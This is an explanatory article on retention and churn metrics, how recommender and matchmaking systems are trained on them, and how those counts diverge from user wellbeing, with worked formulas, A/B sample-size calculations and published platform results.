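# Retention and Quit Rates as Targets for Machine Learning, and How They Differ from User Wellbeing

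## What retention and quit rates measure

Retention rates and quit rates measure whether people keep using a product. The retention rate is the share of a defined group of users who come back within a set period, such as the next day or the seventh day. The quit rate, which the industry calls churn, is the share of users who stop using the product within a set period. Social networks, streaming services, games and chatbots can compute both easily because their servers already log every visit. Companies report figures like these to investors, use them to choose between versions of a product, and train machine-learning systems to improve them.

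Wellbeing, by contrast, is how well a person's life goes for them, including their satisfaction, their mental health and whether they endorse how they spend their time. Server logs don't record it, so a company that wants to know whether it benefits its users usually relies on a proxy, a measured quantity used in place of the one it cares about. Visits are the most readily available proxy. How good a proxy they are depends partly on exactly what is being counted, which is less obvious than it seems.

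### Retention rate

Analysts usually compute retention for a cohort, meaning the people who started using a product on the same date:

Day-N retention = cohort members who return on day N ÷ all cohort members

Suppose 1,000 people install an app on a Monday. On Tuesday 400 of them open it again, and on the following Monday 250 do. Next-day retention is 400/1,000, or 40%, and seventh-day retention is 250/1,000, or 25%. The difference of 150 is not necessarily the number of people who left in between, because some of the 250 may have skipped Tuesday. Nor can all 750 people absent on day 7 be counted as having quit, since they would include someone who opens the app every day except that second Monday.

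Some analysts count a person as retained on day 7 only if the person returns on exactly that day; others also count a return on any later day. Adobe, which sells analytics software, calls these "bounded" and "unbounded" retention. The choice can more than double the reported rate. In an example from *How time works in a retention analysis*, a help page from Amplitude, another analytics vendor, 254 people start on June 7. Seventy-two of them return on June 10, so bounded day-3 retention is 28.3%. Unbounded retention is 66.1%, because 168 return on June 10 or later.

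Analytics tools define a "day" differently. By default, Amplitude counts days in 24-hour periods from each user's first action, but it also offers calendar dates. Under calendar dates, someone who installs an app at 11:50 p.m. and is still using it at 12:10 a.m. counts as having returned the next day. Google describes its daily cohorts by date, so for the January 1 cohort, the day-1 column counts the people who came back on January 2.

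Recent cohorts can also distort retention curves. Amplitude's *How the Retention Analysis chart calculates retention* shows an unbounded retention curve that rises over a month from about 3.75% to 4.1%. The curve rises because the software removes users who have not yet had time to reach the later days from the denominator, not because users became more loyal.

### Quit rate and expected stay

For a subscription the basic formula is:

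Monthly quit rate = subscribers who cancel during the month ÷ subscribers at the start of the month

A cancellation has a clear date, but users of a free app rarely announce that they are leaving, so the company has to decide how long an absence counts as quitting. A seven-day limit counts people who don't open the app during a two-week holiday as having quit, while a ninety-day limit means the company waits three months to learn that it lost someone. Subscriptions can be ambiguous too. In its annual report for 2025, *Form 20-F*, the music service Spotify still counts people as subscribers for up to 30 days after they fail to pay.

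Churn can be measured with or without counting the people who come back. In *Yes, Churn is bad*, Rameez, a co-founder of Antenna, a firm that tracks streaming subscriptions, separates gross churn (cancellations divided by subscribers) from net churn (cancellations minus resubscriptions, divided by subscribers). Apple TV+ had gross churn of 6.7% and net churn of 3.8%. About one in three people who cancel a streaming service resubscribe within six months. Of those who sign up, 32% are still subscribed at month 12 without ever having cancelled. Including those who cancelled and returned raises the figure to 50%.

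Companies watch small changes in the quit rate because of what they do to the length of a customer's stay. Suppose that every subscriber has the same chance c of quitting each month, however long they have been there. Call the expected stay E months. A new subscriber stays for one month, and then with probability 1 − c is in exactly the position of a new subscriber again. So

E = 1 + (1 − c)E, which gives E = 1/c.

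If 5% of subscribers quit each month, the average subscriber stays 1/0.05 = 20 months, and if 4% quit, the average is 25 months. A fall of one percentage point therefore makes the average stay a quarter longer, and at $15 a month it raises the average revenue from each subscriber from $300 to $375. It also increases the number of subscribers. If 10,000 people join every month, the total levels off when 10,000 also leave every month, which happens at 200,000 subscribers with the higher quit rate and 250,000 with the lower one.

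Antenna's *Q1'26 State of Subscriptions Report* (2026) puts average monthly churn in premium video streaming at 4.6% for 2025, which would mean an average stay of about 22 months. MediaPost's *Netflix Monthly Subscriber Churn Still Lowest At 2%* puts Netflix's churn at about 2% a month, which would mean an average stay of about 50 months.

Those numbers are rough because real quit rates are not constant. At a steady 4.6% a month, 57% of new subscribers would remain after a year, far more than the 32% in Rameez's data. Some of the gap comes from averaging, since the 4.6% gives large services more weight and the 32% treats all services equally. Most of the rest is probably because new subscribers quit much more readily than people who have been paying for years, who make up most of the subscribers in the monthly figure. The formula 1/c is therefore a poor forecast of how long a new subscriber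 will stay, though it is still a good guide to what a lower quit rate is worth.

### Daily active users and engagement

Daily active users (DAU) are the people who use a product on a given day:

DAU = number of different users with at least one qualifying action that day

Each company decides who counts as an active user, and the threshold is low. Snap's *2025 Annual Report* counts any registered, logged-in user who visits Snapchat at least once in a defined 24-hour period. Snap then averages the daily counts over a quarter. Spotify reports monthly users and counts anyone who has played content for "greater than zero milliseconds" in the last thirty days.

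The count also depends on what a "user" is. One person may hold several Spotify accounts and be counted several times. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, tries to count people, using machine-learning models to guess which accounts belong to the same person. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) gives an average of 3.56 billion daily active people in March 2026, with an error margin of about 3%, or more than 100 million people. Meta (2026) reported an average of 3.60 billion for June.

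DAU reflects both retention and recruitment. If 1,000 people install the app from the earlier example every day, and every cohort behaves like the first, then today's users include 1,000 newcomers, 400 people who joined yesterday, 250 who joined a week ago, and so on. Advertising that brings in more newcomers raises the total even if nobody is more likely to return. Events outside the product can lower it. Meta attributed a slight dip in early 2026 to internet disruptions in Iran and a restriction on WhatsApp in Russia.

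Engagement means the actions that a company records during use, such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent watching. A typical formula divides actions by opportunities:

Click rate = clicks on an item ÷ times the item appeared on someone's screen

Thirty clicks in 1,000 appearances is a click rate of 3%. A figure like this doesn't show which actions were counted, or whether it was averaged over items, visits or people. Ten minutes of watching per visit, for example, is not the same as ten minutes per day.

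People in the industry use "retention" and "engagement" inconsistently. Meta describes its count of daily active people as a measure of engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, classes daily active users as a retention measure because it reflects a person's active choice to use the platform. It reserves "engagement" for actions on particular items. This usage is clearer, and it matches how the two quantities relate inside companies. According to *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), executives care most about long-run retention and value engagement as a means to it. Teams often get short-term engagement targets mainly because engagement is easier to measure.

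### Ranking models, gradient descent and A/B tests

A ranking model scores the items a service could show a user and puts the highest-scoring ones first. On most social platforms, the core of the score is a weighted sum of predicted actions. Suppose the model gives post A a 10% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a comment, and post B a 6% chance of a click and a 3% chance of a comment. If a comment counts ten times as much as a click, A scores 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 and B scores 0.06 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.36, so B ranks first. If the two actions count equally, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.09, so A ranks first. According to Cunningham, the predictions are based largely on how often the user has responded to similar items and how often other users have responded to the same item. Real systems add hundreds of adjustments, for instance to rank spam lower.

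Those predictions come from a model with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which engineers usually set by gradient descent. This procedure repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that most reduces the model's error. For example, a toy model might have a single parameter w, its estimate of the chance of a click. Suppose w starts at 0.2 and the user clicks, so the right answer was 1. If the error is (1 − w)², its slope at 0.2 is −1.6, so the error falls as w rises. Gradient descent moves w against the slope by a small fraction of the slope's size. If that fraction is a tenth, w moves to 0.36, and a second step on the same record takes it to 0.488. A real system does this for millions of parameters or more, over a huge number of records with and without clicks, and settles on estimates that fit them all reasonably well. The number that the procedure is set to raise or lower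 is called its objective, and engineers have to be able to compute it from the data they hold. A click is logged within seconds, while a return visit the next week is logged later and takes more work to turn into a training signal.

An A/B test is an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the product change. With next-day retention around 40% and 1,000 users in each group, luck alone commonly produces gaps of about two percentage points. With a million users in each, the typical gap shrinks to 0.07 points, so a large platform can detect effects that a small one would miss. Cunningham and colleagues report that tests used to decide whether to launch a change typically run for one or two weeks. Companies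 also hold new features back from a group of users, usually for six to twelve months, to measure the combined effect of a team's work.

*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on a video platform with millions of users. The researchers changed the training data so that a video someone opened and then lost interest in no longer counted as a plain success. Next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%, which they consider substantial at that scale.

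### Four users

A hypothetical app for people who sleep badly offers breathing exercises and a feed of soothing videos. Four people install it on the same day.

Ada does a ten-minute exercise in the app every night, sleeps better and is glad she found it. Ben also opens the app every night, but he ends up watching videos for an hour and wishes he had put the phone away. Chloe tries the exercises for three days, gets nothing from them and deletes the app in annoyance. Dev also tries them for three days. They help him sleep soundly, and he deletes the app because he no longer needs it.

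| User | Visit on day 7 | Status after 30 days | The user's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Retained | Glad |
| Ben | Yes | Retained | Regrets it |
| Chloe | No | Quit | Dissatisfied |
| Dev | No | Quit | Problem solved |

The company has only the two middle columns, in which Ada and Ben are identical, and so are Chloe and Dev. Seventh-day retention is 50%. It would still be 50% if the company fixed whatever keeps Ben up at night, so that he used the app as Ada does, or if the exercises had worked as well for Chloe as they did for Dev. But if a redesign gave Dev a reason to keep checking an app he no longer needs, retention would rise to 75%, and he would be no better off.

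Engagement data would rank Ada and Ben in the wrong order. Ben's hour of video counts as more watch time than Ada's ten-minute exercise, so he would appear to be the more successful case. Zou and colleagues make the same complaint about real systems, most of which log a disappointing video simply as a click. They also note that people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. How often people who return also benefit is an empirical question that an example with four invented people cannot answer.

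Customers like Dev are familiar in some industries. Rameez points to dating and weight-loss apps, which promise customers that they will stop needing the app, and lists ways to make money anyway, such as offering discounted annual plans or selling gift ideas and wedding planning to people who have found a partner. This is reasonable commercial advice, and it treats Dev's departure as lost revenue, which it is for the company.

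Somebody would have to ask the four people about their experience to tell them apart. Cunningham and colleagues class surveys about a person's overall experience separately from measures of retention and engagement. Such a survey could distinguish Ada from Ben, but if it appears only inside the app, it won't reach Chloe and Dev, who have deleted it.

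## How a return or a quit becomes a training signal

Gradient descent can change a model only in response to an error written as a function of the model's parameters. Engineers can easily write such a function for predicted clicks, but they can't write one for a return visit, because it happens hours or days after the model has ranked its last item and depends on the person's mood, their workload and what else is on their phone.

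Engineers can work around this in several ways. They can train a model to predict who will quit, and have another program act on the predictions. They can train a model on a surrogate, an early signal that tends to come before a return, such as a saved post. Or they can score the actions a system tries by whether the user returns, and use reinforcement learning to make the system more likely to repeat those that score well.

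### Predicting quits from logs

Old logs supply exercises with known answers. Each record describes a user at some moment by a number x, such as the days since their last visit, and carries a label y, which is 1 if the user then quit and 0 if not. The simplest suitable model, logistic regression, converts x into a probability of quitting:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx))

Here w is the parameter to learn. The usual objective is the log-loss:

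L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

When a user quits, the loss is 0.11 if the model had predicted a 90% chance of quitting and 2.30 if it had predicted 10%. Confident mistakes therefore produce the largest losses.

The slope of L with respect to w is a product of simpler slopes. L changes with p at the rate (p − y)/[p(1 − p)], p changes with wx at the rate p(1 − p), and wx changes with w at the rate x. The p(1 − p) terms cancel, which leaves

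dL/dw = (p − y)x

Suppose x is a player's current run of losses in a game and w starts at 0, so the model forecasts a 50% chance of quitting for every player. A player on two losses quits. The gradient is (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1. Training moves w in the opposite direction by a tenth of that amount, to 0.1, which raises the forecast for players on two losses to 55%. Had the player stayed, w would have moved to −0.1. Real models have many features, each with its own weight, and update every weight with the same formula.

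Even a perfect forecast of this kind would not change the quit rate by itself, because gradient descent reduces the error in the predicted probability p, not the number of people who leave. The quit rate changes only if somebody uses the forecasts to make a decision, such as which subscribers get a discount.

Researchers at the games company Electronic Arts used quit rates to choose people's opponents. Their paper, *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017), analysed 36.9 million one-against-one matches from a popular game. Among players who had just lost three in a row, 5.1% then stopped playing for at least a week. The figure was 4.9% after two wins then a loss, 3.7% after three wins, and about 2.7% after two losses then a win.

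Suppose a player who has just lost two games faces one who has just won two. By those figures, the expected number of quitters is 0.027 + 0.049 = 0.076 if the losing player wins, and 0.051 + 0.037 = 0.088 if the winning player does. A company that wants fewer quits should therefore match the losing player with an opponent they can beat.

The full system pairs all waiting players to minimize expected quits. Logistic regression uses a player's last ten matches, recent playing time and next match result to estimate the chance that they will then go eight hours without playing again. A skill rating gives the probability of each result. For every possible pair, the program adds the two players' expected quit risks, and a standard matching algorithm finds the set of pairs with the lowest total, with no bonus for fair matches. If quit risk depended only on the next result, matching by skill would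 be the best policy when two draws cause fewer quits than a win and a loss, and the worst when they cause more.

Chen and colleagues tested their matching method only in simulation. In pools of 200 to 500 simulated players, it kept about 0.7% more people playing after each round than matching by skill did, but in pools of 100, matching by skill did better. They extrapolate a 15% gain over 20 rounds, but each simulated round drew fresh players, so they never observed gains accumulating.

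The simulation also favors the method, because the same model chose the pairs and determined which simulated players quit, so its mistakes could not show up in the results. The model learned from observed streaks, which do not prove that losing makes people leave, because tired players may both lose more and stop sooner.

Chen and colleagues don't report using the system in a live game. Electronic Arts (EA) obtained a matchmaking patent in 2020, and according to Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent No. 10,610,786*, its possible criteria include predicted retention, skill, play style and time spent waiting. A patent isn't evidence that a company uses the invention. In *fair play and dynamic difficulty adjustment*, EA denies that its FIFA, Madden or NHL games ever contained technology for adjusting difficulty, but adjusting difficulty is different from choosing opponents.

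Other researchers have since extended the idea. INFORMS's press release *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026) describes an analysis of 5.4 million matches on the chess site Lichess, in which optimized matchmaking raised engagement by 4% to 6% over matching by skill. This gain was also modelled, not measured in a live trial. The study behind it, *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, also solves a simplified case with two skill levels, in which players quit only after a losing streak. The best policy in that case makes as many matches as possible between low-skilled players in no danger of quitting and high-skilled players one loss away from quitting. Total engagement rises because the weaker players take losses that would have made the stronger players quit.

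### Training on a surrogate

A visit next month makes a poor training label because it arrives late and hundreds of items the person saw in the meantime could have contributed to it. Developers can instead train on a surrogate, an earlier signal that stands in for the visit and can be tied to a particular item.

Pinterest, where people save images called Pins to their own profiles, built a surrogate from those saves. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) define a label that is 1 if a user saved a Pin and then either saw it again in their profile the same day or tapped on it within about a week. People tap on roughly 9% of saved Pins in that time. Pinterest already trained its ranking model with log-loss to predict four actions, including saves and clicks. The engineers added a fifth term for "saved and revisited" and weighted the new prediction 1.27 times as heavily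 as a save in the ranking score. If a user is equally likely to save two Pins, the one that people tend to go back to now ranks higher.

The company tested the change for two months in 2025 with about 12 million users in each group. The number of active users rose by 0.1%, total time spent by 0.39% and saves by 0.94%.

Before that test, the evidence for the surrogate was a correlation: people who revisited a Pin sooner were active on more days in the following month. But active people may simply come back sooner, as Jiang and colleagues point out. The test used random assignment, so it shows that the new ranking as a whole brought more people back. It doesn't show that the revisits caused this, because saves and time spent also rose.

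With the new label, Pins about beauty, architecture and entertainment, which people often revisit, also gained saves, while Pins about finance, health and quotations tended to lose them. Health, parenting and craft Pins had high save rates but low revisit rates. Perhaps some people followed the advice and had no reason to look at it again, much as Dev no longer needed the sleep app, in which case the label would record a zero even though the Pin had helped them.

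### Training on the return itself

Reinforcement learning can use the return directly, and a system with two items is enough to show how. Suppose it shows each user item A with probability p, and item B otherwise. Of those who see A, 42% return the next day, and of those who see B, 40% do. The system has one parameter, the logit z, which sets p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 0 the two items are equally likely, and a higher z means that A appears more often. The expected return rate is

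J = 0.42p + 0.40(1 − p)

Since p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p), the gradient is

dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(0.42 − 0.40)

At p = 0.5 this is 0.005. It is positive, so a procedure that tries to raise J will raise z and show A more often. (Raising J is the same as lowering a loss of −J, so this still counts as gradient descent.)

The system doesn't need to know either percentage in advance. It can show items at random and adjust z each time somebody returns, in proportion to 1 − p if that person saw A and to −p if they saw B. It leaves z unchanged when somebody doesn't return. Out of 1,000 users at p = 0.5, 500 see A and 210 of them return, while 500 see B and 200 return. The adjustments sum to (210 − 200) × 0.5 = 5, or 0.005 per user, which is the gradient above. The system doesn't have to differentiate the return itself, because the return is just a 1 or 0 that multiplies the slope of the log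 of the probability of showing what the person saw.

With enough training, even a gap of two percentage points leads the system to show A to almost everyone, because the gradient shrinks as p, the probability of showing A, approaches 1 but never changes sign. This takes a lot of data, since B would come out ahead by chance in about a quarter of such groups of 1,000 users.

The percentages also don't show why people return or quit. Item A might be Ada's breathing exercise or Ben's videos, and item B might have bored people like Chloe or cured people like Dev. The gradient is 0.005 in every case, and training favours A.

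Real feeds show users many items before they leave, so the system has to spread the credit for a return over all of them. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), at Tsinghua University and the retailer JD.com, made an early attempt at this in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*. They rewarded the system for clicks, for further scrolling and for quick returns. The return reward was β/v, where v is the time between two visits and β is a constant, so halving the gap doubled the reward. They tested the system on synthetic and logged data.

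### RLUR, a system that trained on return times

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, ran such a system with live users. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) call it RLUR in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*.

Each time a user's app requests videos, RLUR receives a state, which includes the user's age, gender and location, their reactions to recent videos, and the features of the videos available. Other models have already predicted eight reactions to each video, including watch time, likes, follows and comments. RLUR then produces an action, which is a set of eight weights between 0 and 4. The weights determine how much each predicted reaction counts toward a video's score for that request, and the app shows the user the six videos with the highest scores.

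The quantity to reduce is the returning time, the gap between the last request of one visit and the first request of the next. If a user's successive gaps are T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, the total cost is

T₁ + 0.95T₂ + 0.95²T₃ + …

so later gaps count for a little less.

No one can differentiate a person's absence with respect to eight ranking weights. RLUR therefore trains a second network, called the critic, to estimate the future cost Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. The critic's loss compares its estimate with a better-informed one made a step later:

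Loss = [Q(s, a) − (r + γQ(s′, a′))]²

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action RLUR would take in it. During a visit, r is 0 and γ is 1, so training moves each estimate towards the estimate for the next request. At the last request of a visit, r is the returning time and γ is 0.95. Suppose a user stays away for 10 hours and the critic estimates that the discounted sum of returning times from the next visit onwards is 200 hours. The target is then 10 + 0.95 × 200 = 200. If the critic's estimate for the last request was 210, the loss is (210 − 200)² = 100, and gradient descent lowers the estimate. Over many visits, these updates carry information about the returning time back to the estimates for the earliest requests.

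Unlike the user, the critic is a differentiable function, so gradients can pass back through it to the policy, the network that picks the eight weights. Gradient descent then adjusts the policy so that the critic predicts shorter absences. The policy is in effect trained against a model of the user, so it can be no better than that model.

Return times are noisy, since a holiday can affect them more than any video does, so Cai and colleagues divided each actual return time by a predicted one. To make the prediction, they chose a cutoff and trained a classifier with log-loss to predict whether the user would return before it. The average return time must be at least the cutoff times the chance of exceeding it, and they used this lower bound as the prediction. With a cutoff of 10 hours and an 80% chance of exceeding it, the prediction is 8 hours, so a return time of 12 hours scores 1.5. They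 capped the score at 3 to limit the effect of very long return times.

Very active users biased the training, because they come back quickly whatever they see and could dominate it. The team trained one policy for them and another for less active users.

The remaining problem was that a return can take days, which leaves the policy little to learn from in the meantime and makes training unstable. The researchers added immediate rewards for seconds watched and for likes, follows, comments and shares, along with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. They also limited the influence of records from older versions of the policy that behaved very differently. A separate critic estimates the immediate rewards, and the policy's loss gives both critics a weight of 1, so even RLUR optimizes immediate rewards alongside returns. In a simulator, a version trained only on return times cut the average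 absence from 2.04 days to 1.96, and the full system cut it to 1.89.

In the live test, Cai and colleagues gave one random group of users RLUR and another group an older method, which searches for good ranking weights by trial and error. The difference between the groups grew slowly for 80 days, then quickly, and largely levelled off after about 100 days. By then the RLUR group opened the app 0.450% more often. It had 0.2% more daily active users, and its next-day retention was 0.053% higher and its seventh-day retention 0.063% higher.

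If next-day retention was around 75%, a gain of 0.053% means four extra people returning out of every 10,000. Ordinary fluctuations are much larger. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *AURO* that the average chance of returning the next day on a popular short-video platform was about 70% one week and 81% another. A company could not have detected RLUR's effect just by watching its retention rate.

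Xue and colleagues built a successor that tracks and adapts to such shifts in behaviour. In a two-week test on a platform with about 25 million daily users, a seven-day retention measure was 0.138 per thousand higher with the successor than with RLUR, with a reported uncertainty of 0.089. Comments, which are much easier to influence, rose by more than 8 per thousand.

### What recent systems train on

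Several large platforms described new recommendation systems in 2026. Most of these train on behaviour visible soon after a recommendation, and their engineers check retention afterwards.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) explains why Pinterest took this approach. Return visits are sparse, late and hard to attribute, and a reinforcement-learning reward designed for the home feed may not suit search or notifications. The team instead looked for early behaviour that predicts a change of habit. It took people who had been active on at most one day in each of two weeks and examined what they did on a particular day. About 4% of them then became active on three or more days in each of the next two weeks. Given one person who made that change and one who didn't, a model with around a thousand candidate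 features could tell which was which 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Clicks and light browsing across many subjects at first seemed to predict better retention, but both predicted worse retention once the researchers adjusted for how many Pins each person had seen. Saves remained a positive sign, as did long chains of exploration from one Pin to related Pins ("rabbit holes"). People whose sessions lasted over five minutes also came back sooner, by a median difference of about 2.2 hours. This is a correlation, and it would appear even if long sessions had no effect, because keen users would both stay longer and return sooner.

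The engineers turned these findings into rewards. One credits a Pin for what the user does later in the session. A save, download or screenshot at the i-th later step adds its value times γ^(i−1) to that credit, so if γ were 0.9, a save at the third step would count 0.81 times as much as one at the first. In live tests on the home feed, rewarding downloads and screenshots raised "successful sessions" by 0.36%. A session counts as successful if it includes at least one search, save, tap on a Pin or similar action. Weekly active users rose by about 0.1%. A different reward doubled the weight of training examples in which someone engaged with a subject outside their usual interests, and saves from the home feed rose by 0.42%.

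Netflix also reweights training examples. *GenRec* (2026) describes a recommendation system, built on a large language model, whose training multiplies each example's loss by a score from separate reward models. The score is higher for viewing that encourages members to return or to explore more of the catalogue. Doubling an example's score doubles its contribution to the gradient used to update the model's parameters.

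Kuaishou's newer systems do not include returns in the loss. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, for a conference in August 2027) describes a model that proposes candidate videos for other models to rank. A shared part learns from the videos that users were shown, and smaller add-ons specialize in watch time, shares and new content, each with a fixed quota of candidates. The reward for watch time is relative to the user's own history. If someone's recent average is 20 seconds with a standard deviation of 10, a video watched for 40 seconds earns a reward of 2. In a seven-day test in Brazil, time spent per device rose by 0.37%, the number of users retained to the next day by 0.12% and the number retained to the seventh day by 0.19%. These retention gains are larger than RLUR's, but the comparison is loose because the countries, baselines and test lengths differ.

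Kuaishou's notification system trains on clicks and on what people do after clicking. *HGenPush* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it scores each video. A video earns 2 points if the user plays it properly, visits its creator's profile or spends time in the comments, and 1 point for each like, follow, share or comment. It loses 2 points if the user skips it quickly, 5 for a dislike and 10 for a report. The system compares each video with the others from the same session. Daily active users rose by 0.181% compared with the previous system.

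That loss doesn't include DAU, but clicks on notifications are a close substitute. Someone who taps a notification opens the app, and under a definition like Snap's that makes them a daily active user. An early version trained on clicks alone had already raised DAU by 0.126%. The result shows that better-chosen notifications get more people to open the app, but it gives little evidence about whether they would have wanted to open it without a prompt.

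*AIGQ* (2026) reports that a system that suggests search queries on the shopping platform Taobao, and was trained partly on clicks, raised seven-day retention by 3.73% in a thirty-day test. That is about twenty times Kuaishou's figure for Brazil, perhaps because the test concerned one feature of Taobao's home page. Orders credited to the feature rose by 10.31%, so some returning users presumably found things they wanted to buy.

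### Gradient descent and the people who choose its objective

Gradient descent lowers the loss that engineers have written down, which may differ from the number a company tracks. For the Electronic Arts model, the loss was the error in forecasting quits. At Pinterest it was mainly the error in predicting actions such as saves and revisits, and in Kuaishou's notification system it was a mixture of clicks and points. RLUR comes closest to optimizing retention directly. Its policy is trained to lower an estimate of future absence, with an estimate of watching and liking mixed into the objective.

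Retention or the number of active users still rose in most of the live tests, including several where neither was part of the loss. The reason is that a second, slower optimizer surrounds the first. People build several versions of a system, compare them in A/B tests and launch the ones with the best results. If θ stands for the model's parameters and h for everything that engineers set by hand, such as the signals, their weights and any cutoffs, the two work as follows:

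Gradient descent: for a given h, find the θ that makes the loss L(θ, h) small.

A/B selection: among the values of h tried, keep the one whose trained model has the highest measured retention.

The second step only requires counting who came back, with no derivative, critic or surrogate. It is far slower than gradient descent, which can adjust millions of parameters in an instant, because a launch test typically takes a week or two and settles a handful of choices. Companies work to speed it up. New data infrastructure at Pinterest cut the time it takes to turn an idea for a reward into an experiment from about three weeks to two days. Small gains also accumulate, so twenty launches that each add 0.1% would together add about 2%.

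Wang and colleagues at Pinterest clearly describe both optimizers at work. To penalize Pins that people open and abandon almost at once, they first counted any view shorter than one second. Overall figures for the home feed improved, but over a longer period retention got worse among less active users, and the home feed drew activity away from other parts of the app. They found that half a second was a better cutoff for less active users, changed the label, and adjusted the ranking weights with a search program that runs outside the model. In a second, month-long test, successful sessions rose by 0.16%, time spent rose by 0.35%, and the trends in daily and weekly users were positive among both more and less active users. Gradient descent worked as intended both times, but the first loss was the wrong one, which people discovered by looking at retention.

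Selecting changes by A/B test also introduces errors. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about one in forty changes with no effect will pass as an improvement, and a team that tests many variants and keeps the winner will tend to overestimate its benefit. Companies probably also publish successes more readily than failures, so the gains reported by Kuaishou, Pinterest and Taobao are unlikely to be typical of the changes such teams try.

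The same two optimizers act on chatbots that companies train on users' reactions, and either one can optimize a proxy until it no longer tracks what it stood for. But people who choose between versions, unlike gradient descent, can reject a high-scoring version if they dislike how it earned its score, provided they have evidence of how it did so. The Pinterest team checked how often people hid or reported Pins, and both rates fell in the second test. The other published results from Pinterest and Kuaishou are almost entirely counts of visits, minutes and taps, which would look the same whether the extra people who came back were more like Ada or more like Ben.

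## Why measurable targets displace unmeasured ones

Pinterest and Kuaishou rely on such counts partly because they have so many of them. A target works well for optimization when servers record it for every user, soon after the event and at almost no extra cost. It also helps if everyone in the company accepts the same unit, and if an experiment can trace a difference in the target to one version of the product. Common targets differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

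| Target | Who supplies it | Cost of one more reading | Delay | Unit | Tracing it to a product version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Every user | Almost nothing | Seconds | Clicks | Usually easy |
| Watch time | Every user | Almost nothing | Minutes | Seconds watched | Fairly easy |
| Retention | Every user | Almost nothing | A day to several months | Share who return, once the company has chosen a period | Possible, but often takes millions of users |
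| Satisfaction survey | The few who answer | An interruption | Hours to weeks | Points on a scale | Seldom possible in an ordinary test |
| Long-run mental health | Volunteers in a study | Repeated questionnaires or interviews | Months to years | Several competing scales | Very hard |

Survey scores are a less consistent unit of measurement than one might expect. Cunningham and colleagues report that people rarely answer below 4 on five-point scales. People also answer differently when asked whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world, so two teams that ask different questions may reach opposite conclusions about the same feed.

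No column in the table shows whether the number matters to anyone. Ben regretted his hour of video, but it is still an excellent measurement of watch time because it is complete, free, prompt and in seconds.

People who want better targets run into the same requirements. Edwin Chen, in *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?*, recalls that engineers at the social platforms where he worked spent a great deal of time measuring active users but had no dashboards for broader goals. Chen wanted a metric closer to human values, but it still had to be fast and easy to measure, because A/B tests and training procedures would have to use it. (Chen's company, Surge AI, sells human ratings.)

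### How many people a test needs

Suppose a company gives n people one version of a product and n people another. Each group is called an arm. If σ is the standard deviation of the outcome from person to person, luck alone typically moves the difference between the two averages by σ√(2/n). By convention, analysts accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect δ. For that, δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times as large as the typical contribution of luck:

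δ = 2.8σ√(2/n), which gives n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²

*All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) describes n = 16σ²/δ² as a widely adopted rule of thumb for sample size in academia and industry. If d is the effect in standard deviations, δ/σ, the rule becomes n = 16/d².

Detecting an effect of 0.002 standard deviations therefore takes 16/0.000004 = 4 million people per arm. If 40% of users return the next day, the standard deviation of that yes-or-no outcome is √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.49, so an effect of this size would raise next-day retention from 40.0% to about 40.1%. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. By the same rule, the 12 million users in each arm of Jiang and colleagues' test at Pinterest were enough to detect an effect of about 0.0012 standard deviations.

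Running the test for longer helps less than it would if each day brought independent information, because the same people come back with the same habits. With independent days, the uncertainty would shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T days, the benchmark in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024). If a person's outcomes on any two days have a correlation of 0.5, a fourteen-day test needs 46% fewer people than a one-day test, compared with 93% fewer if the days were independent.

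Retention also responds slowly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop with 26 experts from fifteen platforms and four universities. It reports that on social media, half of a ranking change's eventual effect on daily active users takes about a month to appear. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, 15% of it (1 − 2^(−7/30)) is visible after a week. To detect an eventual effect of 0.002 standard deviations at that point, a company has to detect an effect of 0.0003, which requires about 180 million people per arm. After two weeks, it requires about 52 million.

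Few tests run nearly that long. Sigerson and colleagues put the typical length at between three days and three months, depending on the platform. They estimate that platforms with over 10 million monthly users each run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 tests a year, so tests on the same platform compete for users.

The same sample-size calculation applies to a satisfaction survey, but most people don't answer surveys. If 1% answer, a company that needs 4 million answers per arm has to show the survey to 400 million people per arm, or 800 million across both arms. Hardly any platform has that many users, and one that did could not keep surveying them all to test every small change.

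Surveys can detect larger effects. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2018 survey of 100,000 Facebook users, which compared people who had a new ranking system with people the company had kept off it for six months. General wellbeing did not differ. If the groups were of equal size, the survey could reliably detect an effect of 0.018 standard deviations, nine times the effect in the example. A large effect on wellbeing is therefore unlikely, but the survey could have missed a small one.

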